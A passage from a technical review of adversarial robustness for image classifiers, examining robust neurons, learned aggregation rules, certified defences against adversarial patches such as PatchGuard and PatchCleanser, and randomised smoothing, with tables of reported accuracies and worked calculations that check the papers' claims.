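| $\lambda=1$ (unchanged) | 67.89% | 41.46% | 16.99% | 3.17% |
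| Fixed $\lambda=0.9$ | 59.23% | 40.03% | 23.05% | 8.71% |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.8$ | 40.79% | 28.32% | 20.27% | 13.70% |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.5$ | 15.99% | 12.51% | 11.42% | 11.07% |
| Learned $\lambda$ | 69.08% | 44.09% | 24.94% | 12.63% |
| Everything tuned | 71.79% | 50.89% | 39.58% | 30.03% |

Replacing a fifth of each sum lowers clean accuracy by 27 points, although in the perceptron half could be replaced with an acceptable loss. At 8/255, the usual perturbation size for this dataset, no fixed $\lambda$ improves on the unchanged network. The paper's most attractive claim, robustness without any training, therefore fails in the only deep network for which the paper reports a full range of fixed $\lambda$ values.

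The unchanged network had almost certainly already gone through adversarial training, because it scores 41.46% under PGD at 8/255, while networks trained only on clean images normally drop to almost 0%. Learning $\lambda$ then adds 2.6 points, and tuning everything adds 9.4. Some of the larger gain probably comes from the additional training, since clean accuracy also rises by 3.9 points. The table has no row for an ordinary network with the same additional training. Hou and colleagues made that comparison on LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and the robust version stayed ahead throughout ten passes of adversarial fine-tuning.

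Gains from the robust layers vary widely between architectures. For a LeNet on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), accuracy at 8/255 rose from 8.2% to 20.1% with almost no loss on clean images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 3.89% to 12.50%, which is barely better than guessing. MLP-Mixer, an image classifier made of perceptrons, improved the most. In the eight-block version, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 0.73% to 32.66%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Hou and colleagues report no other attack on this model.

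The robust layer also needs much more memory. An ordinary layer can add up its terms as it computes them, but IRLS needs every individual term at each step. A convolution with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 window has 576 terms per output, or about 38 million terms for the roughly 65,000 outputs of a 32 × 32 image. Storing the terms of this one layer for a batch of 128 images would take about 19 gigabytes at standard precision. Hou and colleagues describe the mode without tuning as having "zero cost", but this refers to training. They give no running times, and say that they used narrow ResNets in some experiments to reduce computation.

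### A one-step estimate inherits its starting point

The paper's theoretical case for robustness is a theorem about the influence function after one IRLS step. It uses the contamination model, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies to poisoned training samples, and treats the terms of a single neuron as the sample. Let $m_0$ be the mean of the clean terms and $m_1$ the estimate after one step from it. According to the theorem, a contaminating term at $\Delta$ has an influence proportional to

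$$\frac{\Delta-m_1}{\lvert\Delta-m_0\rvert},$$

which stays bounded however extreme $\Delta$ becomes. For the ordinary sum, the influence is proportional to $\Delta-m_0$ and has no bound.

The proof assumes that the contamination leaves the clean terms' distances from the starting mean practically unchanged. But the starting mean is the non-robust estimate that the method is meant to replace, and a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination moves it by $\varepsilon(\Delta-m_0)$. With this movement included, the influence on the one-step average is

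$$\frac{w(\Delta)\,(\Delta-m_1)}{\frac1D\sum_d w_d}+c\,(\Delta-m_0),\qquad c=\frac{\sum_d \operatorname{sign}(t_d-m_0)\,\dfrac{t_d-m_1}{(t_d-m_0)^2}}{\sum_d \dfrac{1}{\lvert t_d-m_0\rvert}},$$

where $w_d=1/\lvert t_d-m_0\rvert$, $w(\Delta)=1/\lvert\Delta-m_0\rvert$ and $c$ measures how far the result moves when the starting point moves by one unit. Unless $c$ is zero, the influence is unbounded. If the clean terms are symmetric around their mean and none lies exactly on it, then $m_1=m_0$, the numerator of $c$ equals its denominator, and $c=1$. The one-step estimate then has slightly more influence from an outlier than the mean does. (The printed formula also uses the sum of the weights where the mean belongs, which makes the influence look smaller by a further factor of $D$.)

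A small calculation confirms this. Suppose the clean terms are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.1% of the distribution is contamination at 10. The mean then rises from 0.5 to 0.5095. One IRLS step from this contaminated mean gives 0.50965, whereas a step from 0.5 would give 0.50015.

For gross outliers, the step is much more useful than the influence function suggests. Once an outlier drags the mean beyond all the clean terms, they lie closer to it than the outlier does and get more weight. If a single term grows by a large amount $L$, the ordinary sum also grows by $L$, and the one-step output by about

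$$\frac{D}{(D-1)^2+1}\,L .$$

This is $0.29L$ for the neuron with five inputs and $0.0013L$ for one with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Each further step divides the effect by roughly $D-1$. The output is still unbounded for any fixed number of steps, so the breakdown point is $1/D$ even at $\lambda=0$. In practice, though, a single bad input among hundreds does little harm. A larger share of bad inputs takes more steps to suppress. If 30% of the terms move the same long distance, the mean moves by 30% of that distance, the one-step estimate by 16% and the three-step estimate by 3%.

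### The worst case when every input changes

The image attacks in these experiments change all the pixels slightly, so neither the influence function nor the breakdown point describes them. If each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each term changes by at most $\varepsilon\lvert a_d\rvert$. An attacker who chooses all the signs well moves the ordinary sum by exactly

$$\varepsilon\sum_d\lvert a_d\rvert=\varepsilon\lVert a\rVert_1 .$$

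The median of the terms can't move further than the term that moves most, so the corresponding bound for $D$ times the median is

$$\varepsilon\,D\max_d\lvert a_d\rvert .$$

The median's bound is never smaller, because the sum of $D$ absolute weights is at most $D$ times the largest. The two bounds are equal only if all the weights have the same absolute value.

The median can reach its bound in the clean five-input neuron, where the absolute weights sum to 1.7 and five times the largest is 2.5. Raising every input by 0.1 changes the terms to 0.44, 0.63, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.84. The sum rises by 0.17, from 2.6 to 2.77, while five times the median rises by 0.25, from 2.5 to 2.75. The robust neuron's output therefore rises about 1.5 times as much as the ordinary neuron's.

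In other neurons, the robust output moves less than the sum. For very small changes, this happens when the weight of the median term is below average, since no other weight affects the robust output. It may happen often, because a term near zero is likely to have a small weight. A hybrid network could therefore gain some robustness to dense perturbations, but the median does not guarantee this.

Hou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix. They compared attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, the overall length of the change, or the change in each pixel. The robust perceptron did better under the first two limits than under the third, and they explain that both the mean and the median are easy to move when every pixel can change. At a budget of 0.05, robust neurons raised the accuracy of a single-layer perceptron, whose only inputs are the pixels, from 12.0% to only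 14.0%, while the three-layer perceptron in the same experiment gained 15.4 points.

Hidden layers might behave better than the pixel layer if the attack affects their inputs unevenly. In a LeNet on MNIST attacked with a budget of 0.3, the absolute changes in the last measured layer added up to 9.84 with ordinary neurons and 2.21 with robust ones. This fits the claim that robust layers dampen a perturbation as it passes through. However, the changes were not measured relative to the size of the activations, so layers that shrink the whole signal would also produce smaller changes.

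### What AutoAttack and C&W disagree about

The strongest results come from a fully tuned ResNet18 of normal width on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues compare it with eight forms of adversarial training, four of which appear below. PGD-AT is the basic method, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. The paper does not give the perturbation size for this comparison.

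| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 80.90% | 44.35% | 46.72% | 42.14% | 62.92% |
| MART | 79.03% | 48.90% | 45.92% | 43.88% | 56.55% |
| AWP | 81.20% | 51.60% | 48.00% | 46.90% | 61.37% |
| DYNAT | 82.34% | 52.25% | 52.19% | 45.10% | 67.97% |
| Robust neurons, everything tuned | 80.43% | 57.23% | 64.07% | 52.60% | 67.56% |

Under AutoAttack, the robust network beats AWP, the best baseline, by 5.7 points, though its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Under C&W, it beats the best baseline by 11.9 points, about twice as much, so the C&W result is worth checking.

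For at least 11.5% of the test images, AutoAttack finds an adversarial version that fools the robust network and C&W does not. This gap is the largest among the nine methods, and AWP's is only 1.1 points. The robust network is also almost seven points more accurate under C&W than under PGD, whereas AWP and MART are less accurate under C&W. C&W relies on gradients and careful optimisation, so the robust layers probably disrupt its search.

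How much this matters for the AutoAttack score depends on which of its four attacks broke the additional images, but the paper gives only the combined score. If the gradient-based attacks broke them, C&W was merely poorly tuned. If Square, which needs no gradients, broke most of them, the model's gradients are misleading and 52.60% may be well above the true accuracy. SPSA, the other gradient-free attack here, breaks fewer images than PGD, which is mildly reassuring, though SPSA is usually a weak attack.

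Hou and colleagues call three of AutoAttack's components adaptive. These components adjust themselves while running, but they were not designed for this defence, so they are not adaptive attacks in the stricter sense used in research on graph defences. An attacker who knew the defence's design could smooth the IRLS weights while computing gradients, or search for adversarial images on the same network with every $\lambda$ set to 1 and then test them on the hybrid.

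Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the robust layers also did better in tests of certified robustness with randomised smoothing, which counts votes over noisy copies of an image and uses no gradients. A real improvement of a few points over comparable adversarial training is plausible. However, recent adversarial training with larger networks and additional data scores considerably higher than the baselines used here.

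### Neurons that learn how to aggregate

Instead of fixing the median as the alternative to the sum, a network can learn its own rule. Bozyigit (2026), in *Beyond Weighted Summation*, proposes two such rules. The F-Mean neuron turns each term into a positive number $t_i^+=\ln(1+e^{t_i})$ and computes

$$A_{\text{F-Mean}}=\sum_i\omega_i\,t_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{(t_i^+)^p}{\sum_j(t_j^+)^p},$$

with a learned exponent $p$. The Gaussian Support neuron gives more weight to terms that have many others nearby:

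$$A_{\text{Gauss}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,t_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\sum_j e^{-(t_i-t_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

with a learned width $\sigma$. This resembles the Soft Medoid, which also favours central values, and likewise needs every pairwise distance. A hybrid neuron mixes one of these rules with the ordinary sum, and a three-way hybrid mixes both with it. Unlike in Robustness Reprogramming, the networks use these neurons from the start of training.

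The learned exponents lay between 0.43 and 0.50. Bozyigit equates the starting value, $p=1$, with the standard neuron and therefore interprets the decrease as a preference for suppressing extreme values. But the formula gives equal weights at $p=0$, not at $p=1$. For any positive $p$, larger terms get larger weights, so the rule is more sensitive to large positive outliers than the mean. With the corrupted terms 0.4, 0.6, 5.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the mean is 1.52, while the F-Mean is 3.42 at $p=1$ and 2.33 at 0.476, the exponent that one of the networks learned. Training thus moved the rule closer to the ordinary mean but did not make it robust.

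The Gaussian rule reduces the influence of outliers, but at the learned width of 4.68 it lowers the outlier's share only from 20% to 15%, and the result is 1.28. A narrower width would lower this share further. But each term counts as its own neighbour, so an isolated term always keeps some weight and the breakdown point remains $1/n$ for $n$ terms.

Bozyigit tested the neurons on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the test images. The noise randomly changes every pixel and is neither contamination nor an attack. In the convolutional network, only the classifier after the convolutions used the new neurons.

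| Neuron | Perceptron, clean | Perceptron, noisy | Convolutional network, clean | Convolutional network, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.30% | 51.45% | 87.33% | 77.73% |
| F-Mean hybrid | 55.17% | 53.56% | 87.61% | 78.41% |
| Gaussian hybrid | 54.30% | 53.30% | 86.60% | 77.33% |
| Three-way hybrid | 55.21% | 54.72% | 86.37% | 77.52% |

The abstract reports a robustness score, the ratio of noisy to clean accuracy, of up to 0.991 for the three-way hybrid against 0.890 for the standard baseline, but the first figure is from a perceptron and the second from a convolutional network. Within the same architecture, the hybrid raises the score from 0.984 to 0.991 in the perceptron and from 0.890 to 0.898 in the convolutional network.

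The ratio can also improve because clean accuracy falls. All three convolutional hybrids have better ratios than the standard network, but two of them classify fewer noisy images correctly. The perceptron hybrids are two to three points more accurate on noisy images, but their clean accuracy rises by similar amounts, so greater capacity or easier training could explain most of the gain.

The mixing coefficients do not show whether the networks rely on the new rules. The new rule receives 69% to 79% of the mixing weight, which Bozyigit takes as a sign of substantial use. But as the formulas are written, the new rules average the terms while the linear path sums them, so the linear path could still dominate the output in the perceptron, where the hybrid layer has 128 inputs. Bozyigit describes the gains on clean images as consistent across training runs but does not report how much they vary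 between runs, and leaves a comparison with trimmed means and M-estimators to future work.

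## Image classifiers that withstand adversarial patches

A patch attack changes the pixels in only one small region of an image. The attacker may choose any colours inside that region, so the attack contaminates a known fraction of the image. Attackers can also carry it out physically, for example by putting printed stickers on a stop sign. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite a digital attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42 × 42 pixel square in 299 × 299 pixel images, about 2% of the area.

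Early defences tried to find and smooth over suspicious pixels. The best of them against this attack had about 71% clean accuracy, but an attack designed to break it reduced its accuracy to 14%. Most later work therefore aims for certified robustness, which here means a proof that no patch of a stated size, whatever its content or position, changes the prediction for a given image. Such a proof also covers adaptive attacks, and gradient masking cannot inflate the certified accuracy.

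### How one patch reaches every feature

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of local features. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, produces a 7 × 7 grid from a 224 × 224-pixel image, then averages the 49 features and classifies the average. Because the last layer is linear, computing a score for every class from each local feature and then averaging the scores would give the same result. These local scores are called class evidence.

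In ResNet-50, the receptive field of a feature, which is the region of the image it depends on, measures 483 × 483 pixels. That is more than twice the width of the image, so each of the 49 features depends on every pixel. A patch covering 2% of the pixels can therefore corrupt all 49 features, and no robust average can correct for that. The same patch would corrupt only a few features if each one depended only on its own part of the image.

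*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet images, although it raised the share of local features that favoured a wrong class only from 59.9% to 84.4%. Each feature depends most on the centre of its receptive field, so a patch far from that centre affects it less. The attack compensates by producing extremely large evidence for a wrong class in some features, which changes the prediction because the network averages the features.

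### Counting the features a patch can touch

The remedy starts with a network whose features each depend on a small region of the image. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so the receptive field grows less from layer to layer. In BagNet-17, the receptive field is 17 × 17 pixels. For a 224-pixel image, the network produces 26 × 26 = 676 features, with neighbouring receptive fields 8 pixels apart.

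To count how many features a patch can reach, take one dimension first. A patch of $p$ pixels occupies positions $a$ to $a+p-1$. A receptive field of $r$ pixels that starts at $b$ overlaps the patch if $b$ lies between $a-r+1$ and $a+p-1$, a range of $p+r-1$ positions. Receptive fields start only every $s$ pixels, so the number that overlap is at most

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil .$$

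For a 32×32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, the formula gives $k=\lceil(32+17-1)/8\rceil=6$ for BagNet-17, so the patch touches at most $k^2=36$ of the 676 features, or 5.3%. For ResNet-50, with $r=483$ and $s=32$, the formula gives 17 features per side, but the grid has only 7.

Contamination of 5.3% is far below the median's breakdown point, and Xiang and colleagues mention the median and the truncated mean as possible ways to combine the features. But the median has the same drawback here as inside a neuron. If an object fills a third of the image, most features may contain no evidence for its class, and the median would ignore the object. The two best-known designs for BagNet instead sum the evidence and limit how much a small group of features can contribute.

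### Clipping the evidence

Clipped BagNet passes every local score $u$ through the function $\tanh(0.05u-1)$, which lies between −1 and 1. Like Huber's penalty, this caps the pull of an extreme value without removing it. The cap also yields a certificate. Let $U_y$ be the sum of the clipped evidence for the right class $y$ over all features that the patch does not touch, and $U_{y'}$ the same sum for a wrong class $y'$. At worst, each of the $k^2$ corrupted features contributes −1 to the right class and +1 to the wrong one. The prediction therefore cannot change if

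$$U_y-U_{y'}>2k^2$$

for every wrong class and every position of the patch. With $k=6$, the right class must lead by more than 72 points over the 640 untouched features.

### Masking the strongest window

PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence altogether, as a redescending estimator would. It uses the fact that the corrupted features all lie in one window of $k\times k$. For each class separately, the defence

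1. sets negative evidence to zero, so that an attacker cannot cancel a class with a huge negative score;
2. finds the $k\times k$ window with the most evidence for that class;
3. adds up the evidence outside that window.

The classifier predicts the class with the largest remaining sum. The table shows a one-dimensional example with six features, in which the patch corrupts the first two.

| Evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum | Sum after masking |
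|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, clean | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| Wrong class, clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Right class, attacked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Wrong class, attacked | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 102 | 2 |

The plain sum picks the wrong class by 102 to 11. The wrong class still wins by 12 to 11 when each value is capped at 5, but masking restores the right class by 4 to 2.

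The certificate compares the most a wrong class can score under attack with the least the right class can score. Suppose a wrong class has evidence $t$ outside the corrupted window and the attacker puts evidence $e$ inside it. The defence removes the strongest window, whose evidence $e'$ is at least $e$. This leaves $t+e-e'\le t$, so however large $e$ is, the wrong class never scores more than its clean evidence outside the corrupted window. The attacker can hurt the right class most by erasing all its evidence in the corrupted window, and the defence then removes the strongest window from what is left. The image is certified if the right class still beats the upper limit of every wrong class for every position of the patch. In the example, all five positions pass. The margin is smallest for a patch on features 4 and 5, where the right class keeps at least 4 and the wrong class at most 3.

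The attacker and the defence can therefore each remove up to one window of evidence for the right class. To prepare the network for this, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet with a mask over the strongest evidence for the right class, which raised PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% for a 2% patch. Clipped BagNet with conventional training reached 7.1%, so about two thirds of PatchGuard's lead over clipping comes from the training rather than the aggregation rule.

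### Votes from narrow strips

Levine and Feizi instead confine the patch by showing their base classifier only a vertical strip of the image, $s$ pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. The classifier votes on the strip at each of the $w$ possible positions, wrapping around at the edge, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps $m+s-1$ strips. It can switch the vote on each from the winning class to a rival, which reduces the lead by two, so the patch cannot change the prediction if the winner leads by more than $2(m+s-1)$ votes. For a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and strips 4 pixels wide, the patch can change 8 of the 32 votes, and a lead of 17 is enough.

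The method is based on randomised smoothing, but there are few enough strips to try all of them instead of a random sample. The count is therefore exact, which is why the method is called derandomised smoothing. Strips also did better than square blocks. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of the test images, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The first certified defence, which tracked the range of possible values through every layer, had certified 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%.

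The certificate is looser than it needs to be because it ignores that the affected strips are adjacent. Xiang and colleagues give the example of eleven votes, C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is correct, W is wrong, and the attacker can change any three consecutive votes. The correct class leads 8 to 3, a margin of 5, which is less than the required 6. But any three consecutive votes include only two correct ones, so the worst possible outcome is 6 to 5 and the prediction is safe. PatchGuard's masking certifies this case.

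### Covering the patch instead of the evidence

Both approaches give up context to get their guarantee, and a strip or a 17-pixel square often contains too little of an object to identify it. BagNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 56.5%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50, and PatchGuard's masking lowers BagNet's accuracy by only about two more points.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the problem by masking the image itself, so it works with any classifier. If a grey square mask covers the whole patch, no adversarial pixels remain and the classifier is usually right. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence tries a set of masks placed so that at least one must cover the patch. Masks placed every $s$ pixels must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide to guarantee this for a patch $p$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, a spacing of 33 pixels gives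 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels.

A majority vote over the 36 masked images would fail, since the patch may remain visible in most of them. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks instead:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the new predictions agree with the first one, return that class.
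3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks. If it is, and an attacker adds a patch, some first-round mask covers the patch and gives the right class, so the predictions can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority prediction fails the second round because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the right class. If the right class is in the minority, the prediction from the mask that covers the patch stays the same under every second mask and is accepted. The final answer is therefore correct in every case. A single prediction can be chosen over 35 others if it stays the same under further masking, whereas a median would follow the majority.

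The table compares the methods, using figures that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal collected. The patch covers 2% of an ImageNet image or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 12 ms |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 4,740 ms |
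| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% | not reported |
| PatchCleanser with ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 672 ms |

With a ViT, PatchCleanser certifies more ImageNet images than any earlier method classifies correctly without an attack. Its clean accuracy is within one point of the undefended transformer's 84.8%. PatchCleanser also doubles PatchGuard's certified accuracy with a ResNet, so the transformer explains only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard with BagNet falls behind derandomised smoothing, probably because small squares of such tiny images are almost unrecognisable.

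Transformers also improved derandomised smoothing, the older approach. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) keeps its voting scheme but uses a ViT as the base classifier. A ViT can skip the tokens of blanked-out regions, so each vote takes less compute. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), switching to a ViT significantly raised certified accuracy without a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

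### Later improvements and one doubtful certificate

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label, and extends it to images with several. *PatchCURE* (2023) moves PatchCleanser's double masking from the image to an intermediate feature map, so the layers before the map run only once.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy in this line of work. With a ViT and a 2% patch on ImageNet, it reports 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser, and 84.5% clean accuracy. CertMask uses a single round of smaller masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and some class occurs exactly six times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

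The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this rule then gives the right answer. For example, suppose the six covering masks give the right class, and so does a seventh that hides all but a thin edge of the patch. If the remaining images all give the same wrong class, no class occurs exactly six times, and the rule returns the wrong majority. An attacker could aim for this outcome, and it might well occur by accident, since neighbouring masks lie only a few pixels apart. The 75.5% therefore lacks a complete proof, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

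CertMask's advantage in speed is also doubtful. The paper stresses that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But by the paper's own formula, CertMask needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 when all first-round predictions agree, and 1,296 in the worst case.

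Training on masked images gives a more convincing improvement. PatchCleanser can be used with any classifier, but it cannot certify an image if even one pair of masks makes the classifier mislabel the clean image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch, PatchCleanser certifies only 1.7% of the images with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another. Perhaps a mask often hides the digit or symbol that distinguishes two signs. After the networks were trained on masked images, PatchCleanser certified 53.5% and 60.0%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

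In that study, the original PatchCleanser was also slightly less accurate against actual patches (72.8%) than the first network with no defence (76.1%). Mask-aware training raised the defended accuracy to 80.9%. The patches targeted the undefended network, so only the certified figures apply to an attacker who knows the defence. Each figure comes from a single training run and 2,000 test images. The low starting point also exaggerates the gain over PatchCleanser as its designers used it. Lyu and colleagues describe PatchCleanser's networks as fine-tuned with Cutout, which hides random squares during training.

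### Patch size, patch number and running time

All these guarantees assume a maximum patch size. Overestimating it does little harm. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of the images against a patch covering 1% of the image when its mask was the right size, and 86.0% when the mask was meant for a 4.5% patch. But *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* points out that PatchGuard's guarantee disappears entirely if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. PatchCleanser has the same weakness, because a patch that is one pixel too wide may not fit under any of its masks.

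Defending against larger patches lowers certified accuracy. With a ViT on ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls from 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a large enough patch can hide the object.

The shape and number of patches also matter. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the pixels, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square. To handle two patches, the first round must try pairs of masks and the certificate must check sets of up to four. With 36 mask positions, the certificate then requires about 67,000 masked images instead of 666. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which extends the approach to object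 detection, notes that PatchGuard's masking is also of limited use against several patches. Clipping and voting adapt more easily because their certificates depend only on how many features or votes the attacker controls.

Some applications need only a warning that an image contains a patch. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alarm instead of recovering the class. It certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, though its clean accuracy falls as the certified figure rises. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 73.6% for detection at the same patch size with a ResNet. These figures aren't comparable with PatchCleanser's, because an attacker can trigger the alarm at will and leave the system without an answer. For example, a self-driving car with nobody to take over would still have to identify a road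 sign after the alarm.

Running time is the remaining obstacle for such uses. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds per image, so it can process fewer than two images per second. Using fewer and larger masks cuts the time to 79 milliseconds but lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet to 44.3%. PatchGuard with BagNet takes 44 milliseconds and has a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Evaluating the masked images in parallel on several processors shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

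## Guarantees from votes and medians over noisy copies

The vote over image strips gives no guarantee against a dense perturbation, which changes every strip. Randomised smoothing solves this problem with noise. A classifier $f$ labels many copies of the input, each with its own random Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

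where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value.

If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, noisy copies of the clean image and noisy copies of the perturbed image have almost the same distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.1 (the square root of the sum of squared changes) can change any class's share of the votes by at most 8 percentage points, even if it alters every pixel. The noise therefore turns a dense perturbation of the input into a limited contamination of the votes, which cannot overturn a large enough majority.

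### How far the vote can shift

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

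changes the smoothed prediction. $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ means that 90% of a Gaussian lies below 1.28 standard deviations. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$.

The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Among all classifiers that give class A to 90% of the noisy copies, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Since 90% of the copies lie on A's side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.64. A perturbation $\delta$ towards the boundary reduces A's share to

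$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<0.64$. Any other classifier with the same 90% loses votes no faster. Because a classifier with a flat boundary does exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The proof holds for any $f$, including a network of any size. But the guarantee is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same amount of noise. The table gives their best results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at four radii.

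| $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The radii are also small for attacks that change every pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 values by 8/255 each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel permits a length of up to 1.74, well beyond most of the certified radii in this section.

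### The price of sampling

An image has too many possible noisy copies to try them all, unlike its strips, so the vote shares have to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set $p_B=1-p_A$ and issue no certificate if that bound is one half or less.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie, which makes the classifier abstain even inside the certified radius.

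The sample size also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability, at 99.9% confidence, is $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies, this allows a radius of at most $3.8\sigma$. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it requires more copies.

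### Medians for numerical outputs

Many networks return numbers instead of labels, such as the coordinates of a box around a pedestrian. The obvious extension averages the outputs over the noisy copies. However, a few extreme outputs can move that average a long way, so a guarantee for the mean needs known limits $l$ and $u$ on the output. If $m$ is the mean output on the clean image, its value on the perturbed image lies between

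$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{m-l}{u-l}\Big)\pm\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This range can be very wide. Suppose a coordinate can lie between 0 and 400 pixels and its mean over the noisy copies is 200. For a perturbation of length $\sigma$, the formula allows anything from 63 to 337, even if the output for every noisy copy was between 199 and 201. The formula uses only the mean, so it must also cover a network that returns 0 for half the copies and 400 for the other half.

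Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the mean with the median. If the perturbation is no longer than $\epsilon$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the outputs on the clean image:

$$\underline p=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline p=\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For $\sigma=\epsilon=0.25$, these are $\Phi(-1)\approx16\%$ and $\Phi(1)\approx84\%$. In the example, the median therefore stays between 199 and 201.

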